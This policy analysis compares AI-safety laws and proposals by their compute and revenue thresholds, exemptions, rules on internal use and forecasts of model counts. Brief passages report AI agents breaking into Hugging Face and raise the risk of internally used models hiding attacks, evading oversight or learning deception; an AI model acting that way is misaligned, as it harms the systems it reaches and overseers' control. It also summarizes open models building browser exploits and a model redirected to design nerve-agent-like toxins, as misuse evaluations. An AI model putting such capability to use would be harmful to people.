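Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations to governments, proposes a different size test from those in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. It pairs the test with a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while the others use 10^26.

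| Measure | Size test | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Safety framework, published summaries of risk assessments, confidential summaries on internal use, anonymous channel for staff |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Framework and both kinds of summary, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
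| Illinois SB 315 | Same | California's duties, plus a disclosure statement, a share of the regulator's costs and an annual independent audit |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Framework, annual independent audit, registration, confidential summaries on internal use |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A licensed verifier that judges whether the safety measures are adequate |
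| Anthropic's framework | More than $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | All duties: framework, tests for four risks, six-monthly risk reports, outside evaluation, security program |

In the three states, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has light duties. It must publish a transparency report with facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it does not have to mention any risk assessment there. It must also report critical safety incidents.

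Even these duties have little force in California and New York. Gluck lists California's civil penalties as applying to large developers, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also limits its main penalties to large developers. The FRONTIER Act would fine frontier developers of any size up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its transparency rules.

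The FRONTIER Act's two upper tiers cover large and very large developers. A large developer's outside auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework. A very large developer's outside verifier also checks whether the framework is good enough, which takes much more work.

The state laws count revenue from everything a company sells, so a supermarket chain that trained one frontier model would be a large developer. Anthropic would count only revenue from AI. The state laws also use revenue from the previous calendar year, so the heavier duties can reach a fast-growing company late. A developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would avoid them until January 2028. Under the FRONTIER Act, the calculation would be redone on the first day of each month.

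The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Governor Hochul negotiated a switch from this spending test to California's revenue test to give the two states a common benchmark, as National Law Review reports. The switch made compliance simpler, but it removed a test that would have covered a well-funded laboratory with no customers.

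### Three difficult developers

The developers below are hypothetical. Each has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, and each developer's spending and revenue are spread evenly over three years. "Basic" means the light duties that apply to every frontier developer.

| Developer | California | New York | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that spent $12 billion and earned $10 million | Basic | Basic | Basic | All duties |
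| Foreign maker of downloadable models that spent $2 billion and earned $900 million | Basic | Basic | Large tier | None |
| Consortium of New York universities that spent $200 million and earned nothing | Basic | Exempt if it is Empire AI, otherwise doubtful | Basic | None |

The laboratory spends $4 billion a year and can easily afford to write a safety framework, but only Anthropic's proposal would require one. If it never released its model, it would not even have to produce a transparency report. The FRONTIER Act's top tier covers only companies with both high revenue and high spending, which Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls a loophole. The laboratory also falls outside the tier below, because it has earned less than $50 million.

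King would let either revenue or spending put a developer in the top tier. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a definition is broader when meeting either of two tests is enough than when both are required. King's change would make this definition slightly too broad. Many ordinary corporations earn $5 billion in three years, and one that trained a single frontier model would need a licensed verifier even if it spent little on AI. A test of spending alone would close the loophole without this side effect.

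Ownership could also affect whether a developer counts as large. California adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates, potentially including major investors, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The statute defines affiliates by control, so a technology giant that owned most of the laboratory would make it a large developer, but an investor with a 10% stake and no say in management probably would not. The FRONTIER Act's definition refers only to control "through an intermediary", which read literally leaves out a direct owner, though a court might well reject such an odd result.

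China's DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in its first funding round, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026), but investment does not count as revenue. DeepSeek's latest models were also below 10^26 operations in October 2025, so the American size tests did not matter. The foreign company in the table has exceeded 10^26 operations. California's definition does not require a developer to be American, and New York's law applies if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this in-state requirement could protect the law from a claim that New York is regulating commerce in other states.

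The FRONTIER Act counts spending in "interstate or foreign commerce", and a foreign company could argue that the salaries it pays at home are neither. Enforcement is a bigger problem than the wording, because a company with no American staff or assets could ignore a fine, and no order could retrieve copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

California has no academic exemption, so the consortium's duties depend largely on its legal form. As a separate nonprofit that no university controls, it has no revenue and only basic duties. If one big university had trained the model itself, its tuition, grants and hospital income could easily exceed $500 million and make the university a large developer, which is a strange result for a law that aims to spare small AI companies.

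### Research exemptions

New York's law exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts the Empire AI Consortium, a group of New York research institutions that share a computing center. Neither exemption covers a new company set up by several universities or a university in another state.

The act gives no reason for the exemption. The most likely reason is that academic researchers seldom have the money or staff for compliance and usually publish their work anyway. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reports that a group of technology companies and academic institutions still spent about $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements against the bill, which may have reached more than two million people. Earlier versions of the bill had already exempted academic research, as MultiState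 notes, so it posed little risk to universities in the state.

The exemption applies to an activity, so a university that sold access to a frontier model would probably lose it for that work. A startup that bought the finished model from the university might have no duties, because it would become a frontier developer only if it modified the model or trained another.

The EU exempts research more broadly, to support innovation and respect scientific freedom. The AI Act does not cover models built and used only for scientific research. According to the European Commission, the act also excludes research, development and prototyping before a model's release. However, commercial developers must notify the Commission when they expect a model to exceed 10^25 FLOP, even before its release.

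### Military and national-security use

The EU also excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (*Article 2*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as governments. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, part of the act's introductory text, gives two main reasons: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is a more suitable framework for defense.

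Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells the same system to hospitals and an army must still comply with the act. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that it is hard in practice to separate national security from public security, which includes ordinary policing. For example, if an intelligence agency and a police force both use a program to find terrorism suspects, the police use could bring the program under the act.

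American laws have no equivalent exclusion for military contractors, although their definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful federal activity. New York's law applies only to nongovernmental developers, so a government laboratory that trained its own model would have no duties under it.

The FRONTIER Act has a better rule for secret work because it keeps a regulator informed. A developer that releases a model under national-security confidentiality may delay publishing its transparency report, but must send the report to the Commerce Department by the time of release. This rule would be harder to adopt in the EU, which has much less authority over its members' armies than Congress has over the Pentagon.

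### Open models and companies that did not train them

The state laws have no exemption for open models. AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing it for download. The FRONTIER Act goes further and lists releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, as a change that could require a new transparency report. This is sensible because a release can't be undone. The White House's August 2026 framework, by contrast, leaves open models out.

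The EU takes a middle position. It exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from writing technical documentation for regulators, unless the model poses systemic risk. The rationale is that openness already provides much of the same information.

The frontier laws do not cover companies that only use somebody else's model. In New York, this includes companies that license a model, host it or build applications on it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The main reason for leaving users out, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that a model acquires tendencies such as deception during training, and its users can seldom detect them. They also warn that rules for users can cover too much. Under a 2025 Texas bill, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

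But a company that uses a model can make it more dangerous by connecting it to laboratory equipment, giving it control of a network or turning off some of its safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves argue against compute thresholds on the grounds that danger increasingly depends on the software around a model and not just the model.

The gap is widest when an American company hosts a foreign open model. The developer may be beyond the reach of American courts, and the host has no duties under the frontier laws because it did not train the model. Other laws could still apply, and Rep. Lori Trahan's office notes that the FRONTIER Act would let states keep regulating how companies deploy and use AI. A narrow federal duty for hosts of models above the compute threshold, such as reporting serious incidents, would still be worth adding.

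### Models used only inside the company

A developer might use a model it never releases to trade on financial markets, train a successor or guard its own computers. If the model worked against the developer's intentions, it could spread the problem to later models or hide an attack.

In California, developers do not have to publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally, because the statute defines "deploy" as giving a model to a third party. Large developers must still explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The summaries they send the state are confidential and exempt from public-records requests under the statute, although Gluck describes them as public.

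New York and Illinois have similar rules, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains those in Illinois. In both states, unlike in California, the regulator must agree to any reporting schedule other than every three months.

None of the states requires these summaries from a developer with less than $500 million in revenue. Unless a reportable incident occurred, the laboratory in the table could use a frontier model internally for years without telling a state regulator anything about the model's risks. This may be the most serious gap in the state laws, because a research laboratory with no products is also the most likely to use its best model only internally.

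The FRONTIER Act has the strongest rules on internal use, at least for very large developers. Verifiers would have to assess these developers' internal use as well as their public releases, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend either. Anthropic's framework asks developers to include internal models in their risk reports if those models are substantially riskier than the ones offered to customers. These reports could be six months apart, so a company might use a dangerous model internally for months before reporting it.

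It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them. The act applies when a company puts a model on the market or a system into service, and a developer could argue that a research tool for its own staff is neither. The act's introductory text says that the duties should not apply to purely internal processes that do not affect people's rights and are not essential to a product or service for others. It also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. This supports covering the most powerful internal models, although introductory text is not binding by itself.

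### Specialized biological models

Specialized biological models learn from DNA, RNA or protein data, and scientists use them for tasks such as designing new proteins. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026) warns that the models that speed up drug and vaccine research could also help someone develop a new pathogen or defeat existing countermeasures.

These models are too narrow to fall under the American frontier laws or to meet the EU's usual test for a general-purpose model. Executive Order 14110 covered them through a separate limit of 10^23 operations, but no later American frontier law has included that limit.

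Evo 2, a DNA model that the nonprofit Arc Institute released in 2025, shows how much the lower limit mattered. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so the usual formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 training operations. That is 22 times the order's biological limit but about 1/45 of its general limit. Deleting the word "general" from the state laws would therefore not be enough to cover Evo 2.

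In one survey of 375 biological models, only 3% had any safeguards against misuse. Many of the others may be harmless and not need them. But 23% of the highest-performing models have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open source, so about one in seven of the highest-performing models is both high-risk and open to anyone.

*AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found that purpose-built tools still do better than general-purpose models on specific tasks. It also found that biological models predict the effects of viral mutations poorly, which limits how much they could help in designing a pathogen today.

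The two kinds of model may be most dangerous when used together. Some developers restrict access to their biological tools or leave dangerous data out of training. Arc Institute, for example, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that frontier models may increasingly help users restore abilities that developers removed this way. This might take only a small amount of extra training, far too little to cross any compute threshold.

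A RAND report from August 2026 recommends protecting biological tools and data sets as well as frontier models, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Controls on the most dangerous data would probably work better than restoring the 10^23 limit, because what a biological model has learned about human viruses matters more than its size. Such controls would have to cover universities, which build many of these tools, so copying New York's academic exemption into a law on biological models would leave out many of the developers it most needed to reach.

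## Who can move a threshold, and in which direction

A compute limit that suits today's models will probably not suit those of 2030, so it matters who may change the number. A legislature can fix the limit in a statute, so that changing it requires a new law, or let an agency adjust it by regulation. It can also tie the limit to the largest current model, so that the number changes automatically.

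None of the measures in the table uses this last kind of limit. S. 2938 is the Senate bill on mandatory federal testing from Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat).

| Measure | Compute limit | Who can change it | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Either |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The European Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states object | Either |
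| S. 2938 | 10^26 | The Energy Secretary proposes, Congress approves | Either |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | The Commerce Department, by regulation | Up only |

### Two opposite pressures

Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reports that European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in 2025 that large numbers of models had probably passed the EU's limit, and that DeepSeek had shown a developer could reach frontier abilities with less compute. The number of models is a reason to raise the limit, because a regulator with a small staff cannot study hundreds of them closely. But the drop in required compute is a reason to lower it, because each year more of the abilities that worried lawmakers appear in models below the limit.

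Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how fast the number of models above compute thresholds will grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first estimates the compute of each future year's largest training run from hardware spending, computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. It then projects how many notable models developers will publish and counts those above each threshold, assuming that the compute of other models will be distributed below the largest much as it has been since 2010. In its middle scenario, the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year.

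Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start instead with the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide this share among models of different sizes based on how training compute was distributed from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models at least a tenth the size of the largest.

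| Forecast | Date | Limit | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | 10^26 | About 30 models | About 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2030 | 10^26 | 235 | 61 to 528 |
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 10^26 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 10^25 | 165 | 103 to 306 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, while Epoch AI's come from two alternative scenarios. In the low scenario, investment levels off once companies finish the data centers they are already building. In the high scenario, a single computing cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030.

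The forecasts agree fairly well. Epoch AI's middle estimates imply that the number of models roughly doubles each year, which would give about 118 at the end of 2028, inside Kumar and Manning's range. But both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they share its gaps. When Epoch AI made its forecast, it knew of at least 324 models probably above 10^23 FLOP and classed only 156 of them as notable. As frontier models use more compute, a growing share of the models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP will be obscure ones missing from the database.

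It is too early to check most of these numbers. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, but Kumar and Manning already counted about 30 in April 2025, so Epoch AI's count confirms their starting point more than their forecast. They also counted two models above 10^26 FLOP then. Epoch AI's projection of about 30 such models at the start of 2027 can be checked next month, though it may be hard to verify because many developers no longer publish their training compute.

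The assumptions behind the forecasts are easier to check. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock of chips will eventually grow about as fast. Kumar and Manning gave the most weight to an estimate that assumed 2.25-fold growth in the stock, so their forecast looks about right or slightly low on this point.

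Growth in the number of models matters most where a regulator must handle each one separately, as in the EU. If 165 models were above 10^25 and the Commission's evaluation unit still had the 36 staff it had in August 2026, each person would have between four and five models to follow. Some of these models will fall outside EU law because their developers offer them only outside the EU, for example in China. But companies that heavily modify a model can take on duties of their own, and the forecast does not count them.

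The pressure is weaker in California, where a company writes one framework for all its frontier models. A developer with ten models above the limit has to publish more reports than a developer with one, but it doesn't have ten times as much work.

### A limit tied to the largest model

Kumar and Manning also tested limits that move with the largest training run so far. They project that about 7 models a year will use at least a third of that run's compute, about 15 will use at least a tenth, and 21 or 22 will use at least a thirtieth. The projected counts stay nearly flat through 2028, so a regulator could plan its staffing around them.

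The drawback is that one company's training run can change another company's duties. Suppose a law covers every model with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run, and the largest run is 10^27 FLOP. A rival's model at 5 × 10^26 is covered. If someone then completes a run of 10^28, the limit rises to 10^27 and the rival's duties end, although its model is no less dangerous. The rival might not know this had happened. One of the best arguments for compute limits is that a developer can tell in advance whether the law will apply, and a moving limit loses much of that advantage.

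A rule based on rank would be steadier. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it was released. Under this definition, one very large training run pushes only one model out of the top ten, and older models keep their frontier status.

Neither version adjusts for the fall in compute needed to reach a given ability. A limit tied to the largest run so far can rise but never fall. If the largest run kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the limit would be about 450 times as high after four years. If efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall 81-fold over the same period.

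A relative limit would suit an agency that studies the newest and least understood systems. It is a poor fit for a law meant to prevent 50 deaths, because a model two years behind the frontier can still help someone make a weapon.

### Europe's unused power

The European Commission can change the EU's limit through a delegated act, a rule that the AI Act lets it adopt by itself. Either the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can object, normally within three months. *Article 51* of the Act says that the Commission "shall" amend the limits when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant changes. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators of ability.

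The Commission had not changed the threshold by July 27, 2026, the date of that official text, despite 18 months of requests. In January 2025, France asked for an update before the rules began to apply that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher limit to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to contest their classification.

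A paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, asked the Commission to quickly raise the limit from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower limit included less capable models than the law was originally meant to cover.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi reported that two months later the Commission still had not committed to an update. UDN's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準* reports that in September Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel said hundreds of models would pass 10^25 in the coming years and the standard needed review.

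Pinsent Masons observes that raising the limit would fit the Commission's promise to cut red tape, while lowering it would acknowledge what DeepSeek achieved. The Commission may have hesitated because both are reasonable. It can also leave a poorly set limit in place for longer than an American regulator could, because it can exempt or designate individual models.

If the Commission raises the limit to 10^26, its power to designate individual models will matter much more, and it will need good criteria for using it. The same internal note listed systemic-risk criteria among the items the Commission had given lower priority. They seem to deserve higher priority, since a higher limit without better criteria would reduce the Commission's workload but leave it less able to spot an efficient but dangerous model.

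### How SB 53 narrowed

California considered letting officials adjust its limits but decided against it. The vetoed SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models that could update which models the law covered. Early drafts of SB 53 gave a similar power to the state attorney general.

*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing, explains how this would have worked. From 2027, the attorney general could have redefined "large developer" by regulation, considering, among other factors, whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply to it and whether outsiders could verify the answer. The definition would have been limited to well-resourced developers at the frontier. If smaller or less advanced developers turned out to be dangerous, the attorney general would have had to send the legislature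 a proposal and wait for a new law.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for the hearing on September 11 describes a much narrower bill.

| | Draft of July 8 | With the July 16 amendments | Draft of September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue limit | None | $100 million | $500 million |
| Developers above 10^26 but below the revenue limit | Not applicable | No duties | Basic duties |
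| Independent audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Who adjusts the scope | Attorney general | Attorney general | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

The higher revenue limit mostly helped mid-sized companies. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue would have needed a full safety protocol under the July amendments but has only basic duties under the final law. Developers with less than $100 million in revenue gained basic duties, because the September draft applied them to every frontier developer.

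The committee added the $100 million limit in July to spare startups, using a figure that Anthropic had suggested nine days earlier. It added an audit requirement because it did not think companies should evaluate themselves, but delayed the audits until 2030 because few auditors were qualified. The requirement was removed by September. The committee attributed the removal to opponents' concerns and acknowledged that the governor's expert working group had emphasized independent evaluation. Illinois has since required audits from 2028, two years before California's would have begun.

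The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected to the attorney general's power, arguing that elected legislators should make major policy choices such as whom a law covers, and that the attorney general's office lacks technical expertise. The point about expertise is fair, but their warning about "unfettered" authority was overstated, because the draft listed what the attorney general had to consider and ruled out adding smaller developers.

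The same groups criticized the revenue limit for leaving out small developers with powerful models, such as DeepSeek. The working group had also made this argument and warned that company-wide measures could cover big firms in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. The trade groups wanted the law to focus on a model's risk. That would be better in principle, but it would have required an agreed test of risk, which California did not have.

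Anthropic supported the September bill. It argued that smaller companies were less likely to build powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens, and that without a law, competition could push the leading developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. Anthropic already published most of what the bill required, so it had less to lose than some of its rivals, but its argument about competition is strong.

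The Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, and new ones every year after that. It must consult academics, industry and open-source developers, and it may suggest replacing compute or revenue with a measure of what models can do. The legislature can ignore the recommendations, but it will have a written finding if the department concludes that the 10^26 compute threshold has become too high.

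### The increase-only rule

Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems the bill covers, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A joint resolution normally needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, as a new law does, so the Secretary could do little more than suggest a change. The bill's expiry date may do more to keep the limit current, because the testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which would give legislators a reason to review the limit.

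Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may by regulation increase" the limits on compute, revenue and AI spending, but would have no power to lower them. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation was published. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons.

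The bill requires the Under Secretary to choose the levels that best separate developers who present catastrophic risk from those who don't, taking advances in algorithmic efficiency into account. Those advances are the main reason to lower a compute limit, but an Under Secretary who concluded that 10^25 was the right level would have to leave the limit at 10^26.

The table projects both pressures over four years. It starts with Epoch AI's projection of 30 models and assumes that each year the number of models doubles and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three. The last two columns show how far below the limit a developer could stay while matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP in January 2027. In one column the limit stays the same, and in the other the Under Secretary raises it to 10^27 in January 2029.

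| January | Models above 10^26 | Compute needed to match the 2027 model | Distance below a 10^26 limit | Distance below the limit if it rises to 10^27 in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30 | 10^26 | None | None |
| 2028 | 60 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| 2029 | 120 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9-fold | 90-fold |
| 2030 | 240 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 27-fold | 270-fold |
| 2031 | 480 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 81-fold | 810-fold |

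By 2029 the Under Secretary would have 120 models to oversee and an obvious reason to raise the limit. With two years of better methods, a new model trained that year with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be about as capable as a 2027 model trained with nine times the compute, or 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is 45 times the level at which Congress originally wanted oversight, yet the higher limit would exempt the model's developer from the law.

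An increase could still be right if defenses had kept pace. If they had not, the Under Secretary could only decline to raise the limit, and the gap would keep growing. It is also unclear whether a later Under Secretary could undo an increase. Agencies can usually repeal their own regulations, but a developer could argue that a power to increase the limit does not include a power to reverse the increase.

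Two years is also a long time between reviews in this field. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open models trail closed ones in cyberattack ability by only six to seven months.

The bill gives no reason for the one-way rule. The rule is probably meant to assure companies that an official could not bring them under the law by changing a number. It reflects a reasonable principle, that a government should need more authority to impose duties than to lift them. California's July draft followed this principle more carefully, because it would have required new legislation to cover small developers but let the attorney general lower the compute limit for large ones.

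The FRONTIER Act could do the same at little cost. Its expensive duties apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, so lowering the compute limit to 10^25 would impose only the basic duties on developers that have spent less. Congress could let the Under Secretary raise or lower the compute limit while keeping the 180-day delay, and perhaps give itself a chance to block a decrease.

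The change matters more if the bill keeps its original restrictions on state laws, because states could not regulate the models that the federal limit no longer covers.

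## Whether narrow limits leave most AI development unregulated

A developer below the compute limits has none of the duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 or the FRONTIER Act. Nearly all AI developers are in that position, and critics of narrow limits conclude that most AI development is unregulated. Whether they are right depends on which of three things "unregulated" means:

- **No frontier duties:** no law requires the developer to manage or report catastrophic risk.
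- **No AI-specific duties:** no law written for AI applies to the developer or its customers.
- **No applicable law:** nobody could fine, sue or prosecute anyone over the harm.

A startup that sells résumé-screening software in a state without an AI law has no duties under frontier AI rules or any other AI-specific rules. Its customers still have to obey laws against age and race discrimination.

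The critics' argument rests on these premises:

1. Frontier laws cover few models and few companies.
2. AI below the limits can cause serious harm.
3. No other law reaches that harm.

If all of them are true, narrow limits leave a large gap.

### How many models and companies the limits cover

Frontier laws cover very few models. Epoch AI lists 33 that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, which is the EU's limit. That is about 0.9% of the more than 3,700 models in its database. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have central estimates above the American limit of 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI calls the Opus 4 estimate speculative.

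These counts are too low, because the newest models on the list date from mid-2025 and Epoch AI could not rule out 22 others. Epoch AI separately puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, so at least three models have passed the American limit. Epoch AI's forecast implied that about 30 would pass it by next month, which would still be less than 1% of the models in the database.

The percentages depend heavily on what counts as a model. Epoch AI's database goes back to 1950 and includes many systems that nobody uses anymore. The download site Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, most of them variants of other models. The 33 would be about one in 60,000 of that total.

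Few companies have the heavier duties either. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The article also states that no current model was trained with at least 10^26 operations. But Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, released seven months before Newsom signed the law, took about 4.6 × 10^26, and if that is even roughly correct, the article's claim is wrong. The claim also conflicts with the article's own count, because SB 53 would cover nobody if no developer had trained or begun training a model that large. The estimate of five to eight companies is still plausible, and xAI probably belongs among them.

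Counting models gives a student's project the same weight as ChatGPT. If a country has 1,000 models in use and the ten above the limit have 80% of the users, the law covers 1% of models but 80% of use. How much of the danger it covers depends on which models cause the harm. If only the ten largest models can guide someone through making a pathogen, the law covers all of that risk, but it covers none of the harm from unfair job rejections if small hiring tools make them all.

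The real share of users is hard to work out, partly because popular models are not always the largest. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European limit and below the American one.

The frontier laws also do not cover most uses of the models they regulate. For example, if an employer uses a frontier model to rank job applicants, SB 53 does not require the model's developer to check the rankings for age bias, because age bias is not a catastrophic risk.

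### What models below the limits can do

Grok 3, released in February 2025, is the first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the American limit. Almost every harm that AI caused before then must have come from a system below that limit.

Some of those harms were serious. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly accused tens of thousands of people. The state reviewed about 22,000 cases that the system had decided without human involvement and found no fraud in 93% of them. The system was primitive by today's standards, but it did damage because officials let it decide cases on a large scale.

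None of the known cases comes close to meeting SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. The evidence that a smaller model could contribute to one is less direct, and much of it concerns open models. According to Epoch AI, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in overall ability since January 2026, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open models are somewhat further behind in hacking. Epoch AI estimates the gap at six to seven months, and the UK's AI institute found a gap of four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, so an attacker may get more help from it than from a stronger closed model that refuses.

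An open model may reach the limits. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks. A month before Kimi K3 was announced, the US government had ordered that Fable 5 be withheld from foreign users.

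A rough calculation suggests where K3 falls. If it uses the same share of its parameters for each token as DeepSeek-V3 does (5.5%), and Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the main training run took about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP:

6 × (1.54 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 2.8 × 10^25

Both inputs are guesses, but the total could be three times higher and still be below the American limit. The EU's rules would presume that K3 poses systemic risk, while the state laws would treat it like any small model.

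The best recent evidence on hacking involves GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update. Anyone who compares the old and new code can find the flaw and attack people who are still waiting. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 found flaws this way for six Firefox releases and produced working attacks that needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each to develop.

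GLM-5.3's training probably used fewer than 10^26 operations too. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would have to use more than 550 billion parameters per token to pass the limit, about 15 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. An attack on a browser causes far less than $1 billion in damage, but a criminal group could use that kind of attack on a hospital or a bank.

There is less evidence on biology, and it is mixed. Claude Opus 4, the first model to trigger Anthropic's stronger weapons safeguards, may have been below the American limit, since the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute is 5 × 10^25 operations.

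A more reassuring result came in August 2025, when OpenAI tried to make its open model gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible before releasing it. OpenAI trained the model further on biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran at half their peak speed. The result is more than a year old, which is several times the usual lag between open and closed models.

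Specialized models need even less compute. In 2022, researchers at the drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals took a model that normally steered away from toxic compounds and changed it to favor them. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' toxicity criteria, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and making a nerve agent is much harder than designing one.

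In the best-known incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes how the break-in led members of Congress to propose new bills. The incident is only weak evidence that danger is concentrated among the largest developers, because incidents with open models are much less likely to become public. OpenAI could investigate what its own models had done, but nobody keeps logs for a copy of GLM-5.3 on a criminal's computer.

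The premise about harm is true for serious harm and plausible for catastrophic cyberattacks. For biological weapons, whether it holds depends on small differences in ability that few people have measured.

### Which other laws reach the harm

The United States and the European Union treat AI below the frontier limits differently. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, the EU first designed its AI Act around how people use AI systems, whatever the technology. Lawmakers added compute thresholds only after ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. CERRE doubts that training compute is a sufficient or even a necessary sign of a model's risk.

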